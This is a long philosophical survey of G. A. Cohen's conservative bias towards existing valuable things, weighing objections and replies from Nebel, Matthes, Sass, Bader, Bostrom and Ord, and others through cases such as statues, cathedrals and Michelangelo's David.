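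A commenter on Chappell (2009), in *equal vs identical value*, separates the two ideas similarly. A utilitarian can hold that experiences are good because they are good for the people who have them, and still not mind which people have them. Chappell agreed that on this view people are replaceable without being mere receptacles. The vessel charge is therefore a good objection to one way of caring about statues or people, but someone who avoids it can still make the exchange.

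### The object of concern

Cohen's maximizer treats statues much as Diotima treats beautiful people in the *Symposium*, caring about the beauty but not about what has it. Nebel agrees with Cohen that this is a mistake, and explains it with Robert Nozick's principle that we should treat each thing as having the profile of value it has, which includes the kind of value as well as the amount. People are valuable for their own sake, so caring about them merely as a way to keep total value high gets the kind wrong, even if it gets the amount right.

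A defender of Diotima can reply that if we love someone for her qualities, perhaps we really love the qualities. The philosopher Richard Kraut imagines that Walter loves Sandra for her musical ability and Karl loves her for her conversation, and concludes that, strictly speaking, the two men love different things. Matthes rejects this, as several writers on love have done, by distinguishing the object of an attitude from its basis, and holds that both men love Sandra, but for different reasons.

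That distinction lets Cohen answer Diotima, but it does not establish the bias. Matthes points out that it applies to umbrellas too. When I go out in the rain, I value this umbrella because it will keep me dry. The umbrella is the object of my attitude, and keeping dry is the basis, yet I would swap it for another without hesitation. So I can value a particular thing as the thing it is even when it is easy to replace.

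### Banknotes and dresses

Nebel finds the same gap in Cohen's argument. If value itself were the only proper object of our concern, it would be all right to replace the statue with a better one. Value is not the only proper object, but it does not follow that replacing the statue is wrong, because it could be all right for some other reason. Cohen needs a further premise, that anyone willing to make the exchange must be treating the statue as a mere means.

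Nebel tests this with two cases. In one, two strangers accidentally swap $10 bills. Neither has anything to regret, because a banknote is valuable only as a means, and the new one is as good a means as the old.

In the other case, you own a dress of Princess Diana's and value it for its own sake because it was hers. You lose it while acquiring another of her dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. According to Nebel, it is not obvious that you have more reason for regret than if both dresses were valuable only as means. Yet you need not have been treating the dress as a banknote, or caring only about the amount of value in your wardrobe. So a person can value a thing for its own sake and still calmly accept an equal replacement. If so, Cohen cannot infer from the person's calm that they treated the thing as a vessel.

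A defender of Cohen could say that the dresses are an unusually easy case. You care about them because you care about Diana, and either dress connects you with her equally well, so they may be more like the two foot massages than like two statues. The dress may also lack the right sort of value on Cohen's definition, since what makes it special is its history rather than anything in the dress itself. But Nebel needs only one case in which we value a thing for its own sake without resisting its replacement. If we do resist replacing one statue with another, something besides the statue's being valuable for its own sake has to explain why.

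The defender has a better reply. Cohen's argument is about regretting destruction, but in the example you lose your first dress without its being destroyed, and somebody else may be wearing it. Matthes, a critic of Cohen, insists on this difference. Suppose that two Warhol silk screens from one series are valuable in exactly the same way. Then, other things being equal, you should accept one as a substitute for the other, but it could still be very bad if someone burned one of them. A proper test of Cohen's claim would therefore have the first dress burn as the second arrives. Many people would probably regret that, though perhaps not much.

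Even this regret would not be enough. Quigley borrows an example from Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher who has defended his own form of conservatism. Jill is a painter who cares about making new paintings. She isn't trying to maximize the amount of art in the world, and she has no particular interest in preserving it. Quigley adds that she might destroy one of her works in order to paint a new one that she knows will be less good. She cares about paintings, not about quantities of beauty, but she has no bias towards the paintings that already exist. Cohen discusses an earlier example of this kind by Anca Gheaus (2011 text, p. 220). Quigley says that Cohen saw it was a serious point, but did not see that it undermines the conservative part of his proposal.

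### Could the bias be basic?

Nebel asks why we should still be sorry to lose a valuable thing when the total value has not fallen. Later writers have appealed to attachment, to respect for the thing's status, or, in Nebel's case, to what is good for the thing itself. Cohen might instead say that no explanation is necessary, because the reason to preserve existing valuable things is basic.

Sass objects to a similar reply made on behalf of historically significant things. When the maximizer asks why we should preserve them at the expense of value, Sass argues, answering that we just should is ad hoc and arguably begs the question. This is a little unfair, because the maximizer may also have nothing further to say when asked why we should always prefer more value to less. We can also support a basic principle by showing that it matches our judgments about particular cases, and Cohen thought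 that every sane person is conservative to some degree (2011 text, p. 204). Quigley accepts that this disposition is very common but points out that we might do better to train ourselves out of it.

A principle that rests on its match with our judgements must at least match them, and Cohen's principle covers everything with intrinsic value. Nebel gives the example of a purely sensory pleasure. It is good in itself, but if you could replace the sensation you are having with one that felt slightly better, you would have most reason to do so. Nothing about the first sensation seems to call for loyalty. (Nebel sets aside pleasures that respond to something else of value, such as a parent's pleasure in a child's achievements.)

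Sandcastles and chalk drawings on a footpath are also a problem, because we may be sorry when they disappear but have no reason to keep them for as long as possible. Cohen says it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to end. Seana Shiffrin suggests that prolonging events such as conversations and musical performances indefinitely would destroy them or make them less valuable. Nebel replies that if we let a sandcastle go because keeping it would make it less valuable, we seem to care about its value and not about the sandcastle, which is what Cohen accused the maximizer of doing.

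Cohen could say that we have a reason not to kick over a sandcastle, even to build a slightly better one, but no reason to save it from the tide. This is plausible, but it does not fit the rest of his view. Bader notes that Cohen distinguishes his bias from a ban on destruction, because the bias sometimes requires us to preserve a thing and not merely to leave it alone (2013 text, pp. 163–164). If the bias requires us to protect some valuable things and not others, Cohen needs to explain why, and a basic principle about everything with intrinsic value cannot explain this.

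Matthes thinks that even the restriction to intrinsic value is ad hoc. One umbrella is as distinct from another as one statue is from another, so if being a distinct bearer of value matters, it should matter for umbrellas too. Cohen can fairly answer that an umbrella is valuable for what it does, so it is proper to care about it only as a means of staying dry, whereas we don't care about a statue as a means to anything comparable. But this answer doesn't help with pleasures, or with Matthes's other example, a field of beautiful flowers. If a child steals the bouquet you picked there and you pick another that is equally beautiful, it is hard to see what you have to regret.

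### Must we be attached to a thing?

Perhaps things with intrinsic value call for cherishing only when we are attached to them. Chappell raised this possibility after a workshop at which Cohen discussed the essay. One participant had pointed out that we feel no need to cherish particular things so distant that no signal could pass between them and us. If God told us that he had replaced some of them with better ones, we would not mind. Another had suggested that a rosebush in your garden could be harmlessly replaced with one of comparable beauty, though replacing the whole garden would be more of a loss. Cohen tried to explain away the judgement about the rosebush, but it might be better to accept it and look for the limits of his thesis.

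Chappell also thought of a case that supports Cohen. Organisms that nobody has seen live in an Antarctic lake that has been under ice for millennia. We could make them more interesting by exposing them to radiation, or to a virus that caused beneficial mutations. This sounds repugnant, although nobody is attached to them. Chappell wonders whether interfering with the lake would itself create a connection between us and the organisms. It seems less of a loss if God replaces them before anyone discovers them than if he does so afterwards.

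Discovering the organisms may give us a reason to keep them, in which case intrinsic value alone is not enough to give us one, and the first premise of Cohen's argument is false. Or the reason may have been there all along, and discovery only makes us notice it. We also feel little about the suffering of people we have never heard of, but few of us conclude that it does not matter. Cohen can therefore say that our indifference to very distant things is poor evidence about their worth. But he would then have to explain why our reluctance to part with a Tintoretto is better evidence, since familiarity may affect that judgement just as much.

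## Can someone who cares only about value explain the same judgements?

Most people would be sorry to see a medieval cathedral pulled down, even to make way for a building that every critic thought finer. Cohen treats reactions like this as evidence for a bias towards existing things. Someone who cares only about maximizing value can explain the same reaction more simply, by saying that the new building would not really be better. The critics compared two designs and left out the cathedral's history. If that history adds to its value, keeping the cathedral may maximize value, which would explain the reaction without a bias.

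### Counting history as value

This explanation relies on final value, which can depend on a thing's past as well as its internal features. Sass mentions the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Another pen might write just as well, but it would lack the value that comes from that history. Maximizing consequentialists can consistently count historical value alongside beauty and happiness.

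The traditions of All Souls may have final value because of their history, and they also raise the members' morale. If a reform that made the college more like modern research universities would end both the traditions and the boost to morale, the reformed college might be worth less in total than the present one. A maximizer would then vote with Cohen against the reform. Sass also shows how a maximizer can use the same calculation to decide when to let a thing go, a decision for which Cohen offers no comparable rule. If a historic building is a serious fire hazard and extremely expensive to repair, the maximizer adds up the value of its history, its beauty and its use to visitors, and compares the total with the value of a safer modern building.

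Cohen's defender can ask us to suppose that the new building is slightly more valuable even when the old one's history is counted. Sass doubts that a maximizer has to accept our judgements about such a case. People who are told that a convenient office block is worth slightly more than a historic building may still think of the historic building as more valuable. Their wish to keep it would then be consistent with maximizing value. This could easily happen, but if a maximizer gives this answer every time, the theory becomes impossible to test, because any judgement in favour of keeping a thing is taken as evidence that the thing was worth more.

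### Keeping a cathedral and building one

Sass looks for a better test by comparing our reasons to keep a thing with our reasons to create it. If the strength of a reason depends only on how much value is at stake, both kinds of reason should be equally strong.

Suppose a town could replace its cathedral with a theme park. The park would bring in money, and the town's children have little to do except play video games. Many of us would still keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and is choosing between building one and building the park. The new cathedral would be very similar to the first and would in time acquire the same historical significance. Sass adds that zoning rules would delay the park's opening until then, to make the comparison even. He thinks building the park could be reasonable in this case, although demolishing a cathedral for it would not have been. The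 contrast is sharper with a war memorial. Tearing one down to make room for rides would insult the dead, but a town without one might build the park and put up a smaller memorial.

He illustrates the pattern with invented weights, which we can apply to the cathedral and the park:

| | Reason to create it | Reason to preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 90 | 98 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

If neither exists, we should build the park, because the reason to build it (95) is stronger than the reason to build the cathedral (90). If the cathedral exists, we should keep it, because the reason to preserve it (98) is stronger than the reason to replace it with the park (95). Which is more valuable depends on how value relates to these reasons. If a thing's value corresponds to the reason to create it, the park is more valuable by five units. If value corresponds to the average of the reasons to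 create and preserve, the park is more valuable by one unit, since the cathedral averages 94. In both cases we have more reason to keep the less valuable thing, as Cohen claimed. The maximizer can avoid this result only if value corresponds solely to the reason to preserve, which Sass finds unintuitive because maximizers are typically concerned with what it would be good to bring about.

The weights show that the conservative position is consistent, but only the judgements about the town can show that it is true, and the maximizer can explain those judgements too. If the new cathedral takes a century to acquire its historical significance, the old one would already have had that significance throughout the century. Keeping the old cathedral therefore gives the town more value over time than building a new one, so the maximizer can agree that there is stronger reason to keep it. Sass makes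 the two cathedrals match in value at a single date, but they need to match over their whole future.

But if the asymmetry is real, Sass explains it by recognition respect, an idea he takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. To give a thing recognition respect is to give it due weight when we decide what to do. We respect a cultural heritage by looking after the things that connect us with it, and we would not respect it more by producing as many future relics as possible. Alternatively, he suggests, a connection with such a heritage may be part of a good life, so a person who lived among museums and old buildings but cared about none of them would be missing something.

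These are plausible reasons to keep a cathedral, but they aren't Cohen's. The first is that we owe respect to a heritage, and the cathedral matters because it connects us with it. That doesn't give us a reason to spare a picture painted five minutes ago, though Cohen thought we had one. Sass has a good case against the maximizer, but it supports conservatism only about things with a significant past.

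### *David* and *Eve*

Pugh and colleagues try to find out how much an object's history matters by comparing a famous sculpture with a new one. Suppose Michelangelo carved *David* from some extremely rare material and later realized he could have used it for an even more beautiful sculpture of Eve. He can still make *Eve*, but only by destroying *David*. He is certain to succeed, and everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better. Cohen's view implies that we should keep *David*, and most people would probably agree.

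In a variant of the story, enough of the material is left for one more sculpture, so Michelangelo makes *Eve* and leaves *David* alone. As soon as he has finished, he announces an idea for something better still, for which he would have to destroy *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues think the case for replacement is much stronger here, even though *Eve* exists just as *David* does and has even more intrinsic value. *David* has a heritage, since people have long admired it and it has a place in the history of art, whereas *Eve* and its successor would have almost the same history. If mere existence accounted for our reluctance to destroy *David*, we should be about as reluctant to destroy *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues therefore infer that history explains most of our reluctance, and they suggest that in defending existing value, Cohen may really be recognizing how history makes things valuable now.

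Cohen had already said, in a note to the 2011 text, that being especially valuable because it is old is different from being especially valuable because it exists (quoted in Matthes 2013, *Engaging with the Past*). He meant to defend the second idea, but the comparison between *David* and *Eve* suggests that it is the weaker of the two.

The cases differ in more than history. Michelangelo has only just finished *Eve* when he proposes to destroy her, and we usually let artists revise their work. Suppose he dies on the night he finishes her, and the next morning a better sculptor asks to reuse the stone. *Eve* has no more history than before, but it seems harder to say yes. If so, part of our willingness to let her go came from Michelangelo's authority over his own work, and existence may matter more than the original pair of cases suggests. I doubt it matters as much as *David*'s history.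 Cohen can accept this, but it makes All Souls a poor example for him, because history could explain nearly all of our judgement about it.

The comparison also doesn't show that the maximizer is right about *David*. Pugh and colleagues count its heritage as a source of personal value, and Cohen defended personal valuing. A maximizer would say that the same heritage gives *David* final value, and would count that value in the total. Both accounts predict that we will keep *David* and be readier to part with *Eve*, so we can't use the two cases to decide which is correct.

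### Things that share a history

Matthes calls a thing meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if every candidate substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. He argues that an old thing's unique past is not enough to make it irreplaceable in this sense, since even an umbrella has a past of its own. The difference in history has to make a difference in value. A forged Vermeer, for example, lacks the value a real Vermeer has because Vermeer painted it.

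Several things can share the history that matters. Matthes borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Grau: if you want a guitar because Jimi Hendrix played it, you have no reason to refuse to exchange it for another that he played. You would have a reason to refuse if you cared about his performance at Woodstock and yours was the guitar he used there. Matthes also imagines a world in which objects divide like cells, and your grandfather's ring becomes two rings, each with exactly the same past. Neither is irreplaceable any longer, but you can still value both for their history.

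A thing can also be irreplaceable without having any historical value. If only one umbrella were left and nobody could make another, it would have no substitute, but we would still value it for keeping off the rain. Matthes concludes that historical things are special because they connect us with the past. We cannot visit eighteenth-century America, but the desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence was there. Nobody can give a new desk that past, and Matthes thinks we confuse this fact with the stronger claim that no other object could have the same value.

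This helps the maximizer explain why replacing old things with new ones so often seems wrong. A thing made today has no past, so destroying an old thing to make it always loses historical value. But where a substitute already has an equally good history, as with the guitars, history gives us no reason to prefer the one we have.

On Cohen's account, two things with intrinsic value can never fully substitute for each other, simply because they are two things. As Matthes complains, this makes far too much irreplaceable, including every flower in a field. He also thinks that Cohen leaves out things that do seem irreplaceable. An ancient artefact may be valuable only because of its history, which is not an internal feature, so it has no intrinsic value in the strict sense. If a museum visitor also has no personal tie to it, neither particular nor personal valuing applies.

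Nebel suggests that his wider reading of Cohen, which covers whatever is valuable for more than its usefulness, answers this last objection, because it includes the artefact. But the wider reading doesn't resolve the case of the flowers. It also makes it hard for Cohen to object when a maximizer counts history as value, because he would be doing the same.

### Matching the histories

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, presents Cohen's thesis as the claim that there is a reason to preserve some valuable things, even if more valuable things could replace them. Unlike Nebel's version, this one covers only "some" valuable things, so it allows for exceptions such as pleasant sensations.

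O'Brien argues that our judgements about Cohen's examples do not favour even this modest thesis over standard theories of value. An example favours the thesis only if the other theories get it wrong, and as we have seen, a maximizer can say a lot about a college or an old building. But O'Brien argues that judgements about his own case, Mirrored Histories, do favour Cohen's thesis over a wide range of non-conservative theories. This holds only for people who share Cohen's conservative attitude, so the case can't convert anyone else. O'Brien also thinks that reflecting on the case suggests a different explanation of the judgements that look conservative, one that deserves consideration in its own right, so even people who have the conservative reaction still have to decide what explains it.

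Ordinary examples don't settle the question because the existing thing has a past and its replacement does not. We can try to remove this advantage by imagining a square where any statue crumbles after exactly 200 years, and where the present one is 100 years old. We could destroy it now and put up another that is just as beautiful. People would come to love the new statue as much, and equally important events would take place around it. Keeping the old statue would give us another century of it and then an empty square, while replacing it would give us two centuries of the new one. In its second century, the new statue would be as old as the old one would have been in its remaining century, and its past would be as rich.

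The new statue therefore offers everything the old one has left to offer, plus another century. Someone who counts historical value in full, at every age, should replace the old statue. Anyone who still sees a reason to keep it is doing more than adding up historical value. I think there is such a reason, though it feels much weaker than the reason to keep a cathedral.

The maximizer could also say that a history ending in demolition is worse than one that runs its natural course, and that the total value should include this loss. But that comes close to counting Cohen's bias as an additional value, so it is no longer clear that the maximizer disagrees with him.

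### Is it only status quo bias?

A critic may accept that we are reluctant to destroy the old statue but deny that our reluctance is evidence of any reason to keep it. Perhaps people simply prefer whatever they already have. This would be a debunking explanation, one that explains why we would make the judgement whether or not it was true.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. In one experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate for filling in a questionnaire, and could then swap. Since the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted the other one, but about 90 per cent kept what they had. In another study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations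 of price and reliability. Of the customers with the more reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their existing service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias in ethics. Many people think that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, so the test asks them about safely lowering it. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This would be a surprising coincidence, because few levels could be such peaks. They need to explain why we happen to be at one, or why we should stay where we are even if we aren't. They may be able to, as people can in some other cases. Evolution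 probably found a good ratio of heart size to body size, and the United States may be right not to go metric because switching would cost too much. If they have no good explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

In a second version, the Double Reversal Test, a poison in the water supply will make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave them more intelligent than they have ever been. It would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would also have been good to raise intelligence if there had never been any poison.

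In footnote 30 of his draft, Cohen says that caveats in the article's second paragraph prevent anyone from using it against him. In that paragraph, Bostrom and Ord say they will address only whether the long-term consequences of enhancement would be good on balance. They allow that this may not be the only morally relevant question and leave open the possibility of deontological constraints, which are rules against doing certain things even when the results would be good.

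Cohen is right about the test itself. It applies to someone who thinks that a change would make things worse. Cohen's conservative may agree that a new statue would make things better and still have a reason not to destroy the old one. He doesn't believe that we are at a peak, so he has no coincidence to explain. The second version fails against him for a similar reason. It assumes that if two routes lead to the same result, and the result is good by one route, it is good by the other. If lightning destroys the old statue and we put up a better one, the square ends up with the same statue as if we had destroyed the old one ourselves. But Cohen can say that we had a reason not to go ahead only in the second case.

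The caveats in Cohen's footnote deal with the test, but they do not remove the suspicion behind it, which is that people cling to what they have. If people do, they will probably do so whether they are judging consequences or what they owe to a statue. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and that keeping a thing you are fond of need not be irrational. This would excuse Cohen's attachment to his eraser, but not his view of the statue, because the statue is supposed to give a reason even to people who are not fond of it. Bostrom and Ord insist that someone making an ethical judgement has to do more than register their own likings.

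Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, extends the test to preferences of every kind, so it applies to Cohen again. Cohen's conservative would rather keep a statue than replace it with either a slightly more beautiful one or a slightly less beautiful one. He has to explain why neither change is an improvement worth making, and his explanation is that both would destroy the statue. Whether this is good enough depends on what we allow as an explanation. Nebel observes that critics of status quo bias seem to treat the fact that a thing exists, or has existed for a long time, as irrelevant. If they are right, Cohen fails the test. But Cohen and the maximizer disagree about whether the existence of a valuable thing is relevant, and the test cannot settle that disagreement.

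Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational. People may prefer the status quo because of a deeper reason, such as a reason to preserve existing things of value, which they have only because those things are part of the status quo. He does not claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to prefer something.

The conservative is pleased if someone cleans the statue and makes it more beautiful, or puts a second statue in an empty square. A person who merely liked things as they are would be wary of both changes. The conservative objects only when something valuable will be lost, so a better candidate for a debunking explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

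In a well-known experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described the first programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they described it as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. The outcome was the same under both descriptions, so the wording should not have affected anyone's preference. With the statues, the difference between losing one and failing to gain the other is not just a matter of wording, because one exists and we would be destroying it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Cohen's conservative is making a mistake, but it does show that people can give losses extra weight without justification. This should make us less confident about how strong the reason to keep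 the statue is, even if we are right that there is one.

*Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the charge of status quo bias altogether by proposing that certain ordinary properties of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. On this view, a statue's beauty could warrant keeping it, and we would not have to cite its existence as a further merit. Existence still matters because we cannot conserve a statue that nobody has made. But a maximizer will reply that the beauty an unmade statue would have is a reason to make it, and will ask why this reason should count for less than the reason to conserve an existing one.

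## Is particular value an extra amount of value?

One answer to the maximizer's question is that an existing statue has extra value just because it exists, beyond the value of its beauty. An unmade statue lacks this bonus, so it could be more beautiful and still be worth less in total. Another answer is that existence adds no value, but we owe the existing statue a kind of regard that we cannot owe to a statue nobody has made. Bader thinks Cohen's bias could be construed either way. He calls the first reading axiological, because it concerns how much value things have, and the second deontic, because it concerns how we ought to respond to them.

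Both readings imply that we should keep the statue. They differ on what we should think once someone has replaced it, and on how we should choose when we cannot save everything.

### Which reading fits the text

Some of Cohen's language suggests that particular value is a regard we owe to things, as when he says that it is "not right to treat it as a mere means" (2013 text, p. 148). But Bader takes him to mean that it is an extra amount of value. Cohen says the bias can affect which of several things we should save (p. 156), which suggests that we can add up particular value and compare totals. He also wants his view to be compatible with consequentialism, and on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, consequentialists recognize only value that we should promote. The bias can require us to rescue things, not only to avoid destroying them. Bader also infers that particular and intrinsic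 value must share a scale, because a large enough gain outweighs the bias.

Not all of this evidence is strong. One reason can outweigh another without either being an amount of value, as when a child's illness outweighs a promise to meet a friend. Sass's weights for the cathedral and the theme park measure reasons, and his argument requires that they not simply match amounts of value. A duty to rescue doesn't imply a bonus of value either, since respect for a person can require me to pull her out of a river.

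The bonus reading also fits badly with Cohen's contrast between conservatism and maximizing. If the old statue's bonus is value like any other, then someone who keeps the statue because of the bonus is maximizing value. Cohen says that conservatives "sacrifice value" to keep things that have it (p. 155), but on this reading they sacrifice none overall. Bader takes him to mean that they sacrifice only intrinsic value. That makes Cohen's remark true, but it lets a maximizer become a conservative by counting one more kind of value. Cohen may not have settled on a single view. *Warrants to conserve* finds traces in his discussion of four answers to the question of why we should not sacrifice existing valuable things.

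Someone might argue that the two readings amount to the same thing. At the workshop that Chappell describes in *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, one participant noted that some feature must make it reasonable to prefer the less valuable thing, perhaps its existence or its history with us. On a buck-passing account, which defines a thing's value by the reasons we have to desire it, any feature that gives us more reason to want the statue also makes it more valuable. Cohen would then be making a claim about amounts of value, even if he didn't intend to.

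Chappell replies that we could define value by a narrower set of reasons, the detached and impersonal ones that anybody has. Other reasons could then favour a thing without making it more valuable. This works well for Cohen's eraser, but less well for the statue, because Cohen thinks that everybody has a reason to keep it. The definition would also have to exclude reasons that arise only once a thing exists. Chappell comes close to excluding them when he distinguishes two roles for value: it can make a prospect more desirable in advance, and it can make a thing especially worth preserving once it exists. We could reserve the word "value" for the first role, though a buck-passer will ask what justifies the restriction.

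Sass finds the idea of a bonus odd in itself. Philosophers do not usually regard existence as a property, so it is hard to see how it could make anything valuable. Even if having existed for some time can add value, it seems to add none to a theme park or a state of happiness, so we would need to know why it adds value only to some things.

### Bader's formula

Bader writes Δ(x) for the particular value that a thing x has on top of its intrinsic value. If x and y stand for the intrinsic values of the old thing and its replacement, we should replace the old thing only when

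y − x > Δ(x).

Suppose the old statue, x, has an intrinsic value of 10. A sculptor could replace it with y, which would be worth 12, or with z, which would be worth 14. Any statue that exists has a bonus of 3.

| Statue | Intrinsic value | Total while x exists | Total once y has replaced x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 13 | destroyed |
| y | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| z | 14 | 14 | 14 |

As Cohen wants, the sculptor should not replace x with y, because the gain of 2 is less than the bonus of 3. But y would have a bonus too if the sculptor made it. If we count that bonus in advance, y beats x by 15 to 13. Equal bonuses cancel out, so the sculptor should replace the old statue whenever the new one would be better, as the maximizer says. If the bonus is instead 30 per cent of a thing's intrinsic value, y beats x by 15.6 to 13, and the case for replacement is even stronger under conservatism than under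 maximizing.

Cohen could reply that a bonus should not count towards a decision if it depends on that decision. On this view, x is worth 13 before the sculptor acts and y is worth only 12. Bader accepts this for the sake of argument, but sees no reason not to count y's bonus afterwards. In retrospect, the sculptor has destroyed something worth 13 and made something worth 15. We should therefore dread the replacement beforehand and be pleased about it once it has happened, although we have learned nothing new.

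Such a change of attitude is sometimes reasonable. A girl of fourteen may have good reason to wait before having a child, and once her son is born, everyone may have good reason to be glad that he exists, even if they still think she should have waited. Chappell suspects that Cohen could say something similar about art. Cohen's conservative would not object to a different past in which someone had made the better statue first, so admiring the new statue need not mean approving of what happened to the old one. The bonus reading has trouble separating admiration for the new statue from approval of the exchange, because when we subtract 13 from 15, we are assessing the exchange itself, and the result favours it.

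### A mistake that should stand

The sculptor should replace x with z, because doing so gains 4, which is more than the bonus of 3. If the sculptor makes y instead, y then has a total value of 15, while z would still bring only 14, so the sculptor should keep y. Bader finds it strange that the sculptor should have chosen z over y at the start but, after choosing wrongly, has nothing to correct.

This result is less damaging than the change of attitude. Going straight from x to z destroys one statue for a gain of 4, whereas going by way of y destroys two statues for the same gain, so a conservative should expect the longer route to be worse. Mistakes are also often not worth undoing. A town that built its bridge in the wrong place may be right to leave it there while admitting that the site was a mistake.

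The case does show that the order of our choices can matter. Suppose someone with a statue worth 10 is offered a swap for one worth 14, and later for one worth 16. A conservative should accept the first offer, which gains 4, and refuse the second, which gains only 2 more. If the offers come in the opposite order, the conservative should take the statue worth 16 and keep it. A maximizer would end up with the statue worth 16 either way.

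### Bad things

Cohen says we should love lovable things, and Bader asks whether we should also despise despicable ones. If a good thing counts for more because it exists, perhaps a bad thing does too, which would give us a special reason to get rid of the bad things we already have.

Suppose an ugly monument has an intrinsic value of −10, and its existence adds another −3. We could replace it with one worth −12. The new monument does not exist yet, so it counts as −12 against the old one's −13, and the exchange looks like an improvement. Once the new monument is up, it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. After twenty such exchanges, each of which looked like an improvement to the citizens, the town has a monument worth −50.

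Cohen can avoid this result by limiting the bias to good things, but Bader asks what would justify the limit. If existence adds value to good things, we would expect it to affect the value of bad things too. If it makes them worse, that leads to the series of monuments. If it makes them less bad, we would have a reason to keep an existing injustice rather than replace it with a slightly smaller one, which Cohen would have hated.

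The limit is easier to defend if the bias is a way of responding to things. Cherishing a thing includes wanting *it* to continue, whereas someone who hates an ugly monument mostly wants less ugliness, which a worse monument doesn't provide. This defence is incomplete, because people do sometimes hate a particular thing. The citizens of a cruel regime may be glad to see it fall even if its successor is slightly worse. But they need not conclude that the change was an improvement, and the series can't begin without that conclusion.

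### Choosing what comes next

Bader's case of the doomed building, which is certain to be replaced by an equally good one, is also a problem for the bonus. If we know which new building is coming, both buildings exist in Cohen's sense, because each exists at some time whichever option we choose. Each then has a bonus of 3, so the bonuses balance. Bader adds that if the new building had the larger bonus, we should be grateful for the replacement.

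If a planning board will choose between two designs, neither new building exists under every option, so neither has a bonus, and nothing offsets the 3 lost with the old building. The loss becomes regrettable merely because the board can choose between two equally good designs. We could avoid this by giving the 3 to whichever building ends up on the site, but then any building there would get the bonus, and it would no longer matter which one it was.

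### How large is the loss, and how long does it last?

Anyone who believes in a bonus has to say how large it is. Bader points out that its size affects which existing things we should save, as well as whether we should replace them. Suppose a museum is on fire, and we can rescue either a masterpiece worth 20 or three lesser paintings worth 7 each. The three paintings have slightly more intrinsic value in total. But if bonuses rise steeply with quality, so that the masterpiece has a bonus of 8 and each lesser painting a bonus of 1, we should save the masterpiece, because its total is 28 and theirs is 24. If every painting instead has a bonus of 3, we should save the three lesser paintings even if the masterpiece is worth 22, because their total is 30 and its total is 25. A conservative may therefore sacrifice intrinsic value even when nobody is proposing to replace anything.

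*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post defending utilitarianism, presents conservatives with a dilemma about the duration of the loss. They can say that a replacement is bad once, when it happens, or that it is bad for as long as the original would have lasted.

According to the post, if replacing something is bad only once, the penalty is too easy to outweigh. Suppose replacing your child loses 1,000 units of value at that moment, and the new child would be happier by 1,500. The exchange yields a net gain of 500, yet most conservatives would still oppose it. One reader commented that conservatives should be moderates, who object to replacement for marginal gains but can accept it for large ones, which is Cohen's own position. The example also brings in other reasons to object, because the child is yours and because there are strong objections to getting rid of anybody's child. If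 the example were about a statue instead, a net gain of 500 may well seem enough.

The one-off penalty has a more serious weakness when things last a long time. If a new cathedral were better than the old one by 1 unit of value a year, it would make up for a penalty of 1,000 units after 1,000 years. If it lasted any longer, replacing the old cathedral would be justified, even though hardly anyone could tell in any given year that the new one was better. Cohen's bias was supposed to protect existing things from being replaced for gains this small.

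If the loss instead continues for as long as the original would have lasted, small gains can never make up for it. In the post's example, a person who would have lived forever dies after a century and a slightly happier person takes their place, and the same thing happens every century after that. Each replacement makes the world worse by the conservative's standard. If each world in the series is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first, even though its people are enormously happier.

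Suppose the original person enjoys 10 units of happiness a year, each successor enjoys 1 more than the person before, and each replacement carries a permanent penalty of 2 units a year. After a hundred replacements, the living person enjoys 110 units a year. But the penalties total 200 a year, so the conservative must rate that year at −90, below the original 10.

A reader objected that a world in which people live for ever is closer to utopia than one in which they die. The reader argued that we should compare whole lives, and that a moderately happy life that never ends contains more happiness than a very happy one of a hundred years. This is a fair point about which life we would rather have, but it doesn't change the total, because the successors together live as long as the immortal would have. And if we replace the people in the example with statues, no one dies, but the penalties still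 grow until they outweigh any amount of beauty.

The same reader suggested leaving time out of the penalty. It could be a fixed amount, a proportion of the value that the replaced person would otherwise have produced, or a mixture of the two. A proportional penalty protects a long-lasting cathedral better than a fixed penalty does, because it grows with the cathedral's future value. But proportional penalties also add up over a long series of small improvements. The difficulty seems to come from treating each loss as an amount that later beauty or happiness must make up for.

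### Judging from the moment of choice

A defender of the bonus could insist that we always assess a choice from the position of the person making it. When the sculptor decided whether to replace x with y, x had 13 and y had 12, and those are still the right figures for judging that decision years later. The figure of 15 applies to a new decision, whether to replace y with z. We would then have no reason to reverse our verdict on the sculptor's choice, and we could still say that y should now stay.

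This removes the inconsistency, but it makes a thing's value depend on what people are able to do. The new statue counts as 12 in one decision and 15 in another, though the statue itself is the same. Suppose a fine building is certain to open next year and has the bonus because nobody can stop it. If the planning board then gains the power to cancel it, there is an option on which the building won't exist, so it loses its bonus just when it needs protection.

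It also becomes unclear whether someone who played no part in the decision should think the world is better for having y instead of x. The defender can say how things stood before the exchange and how they stand now, but has no single ranking of the two outcomes. Most consequentialists want such a ranking, so this reply weakens one of Bader's main grounds for thinking that Cohen meant a bonus.

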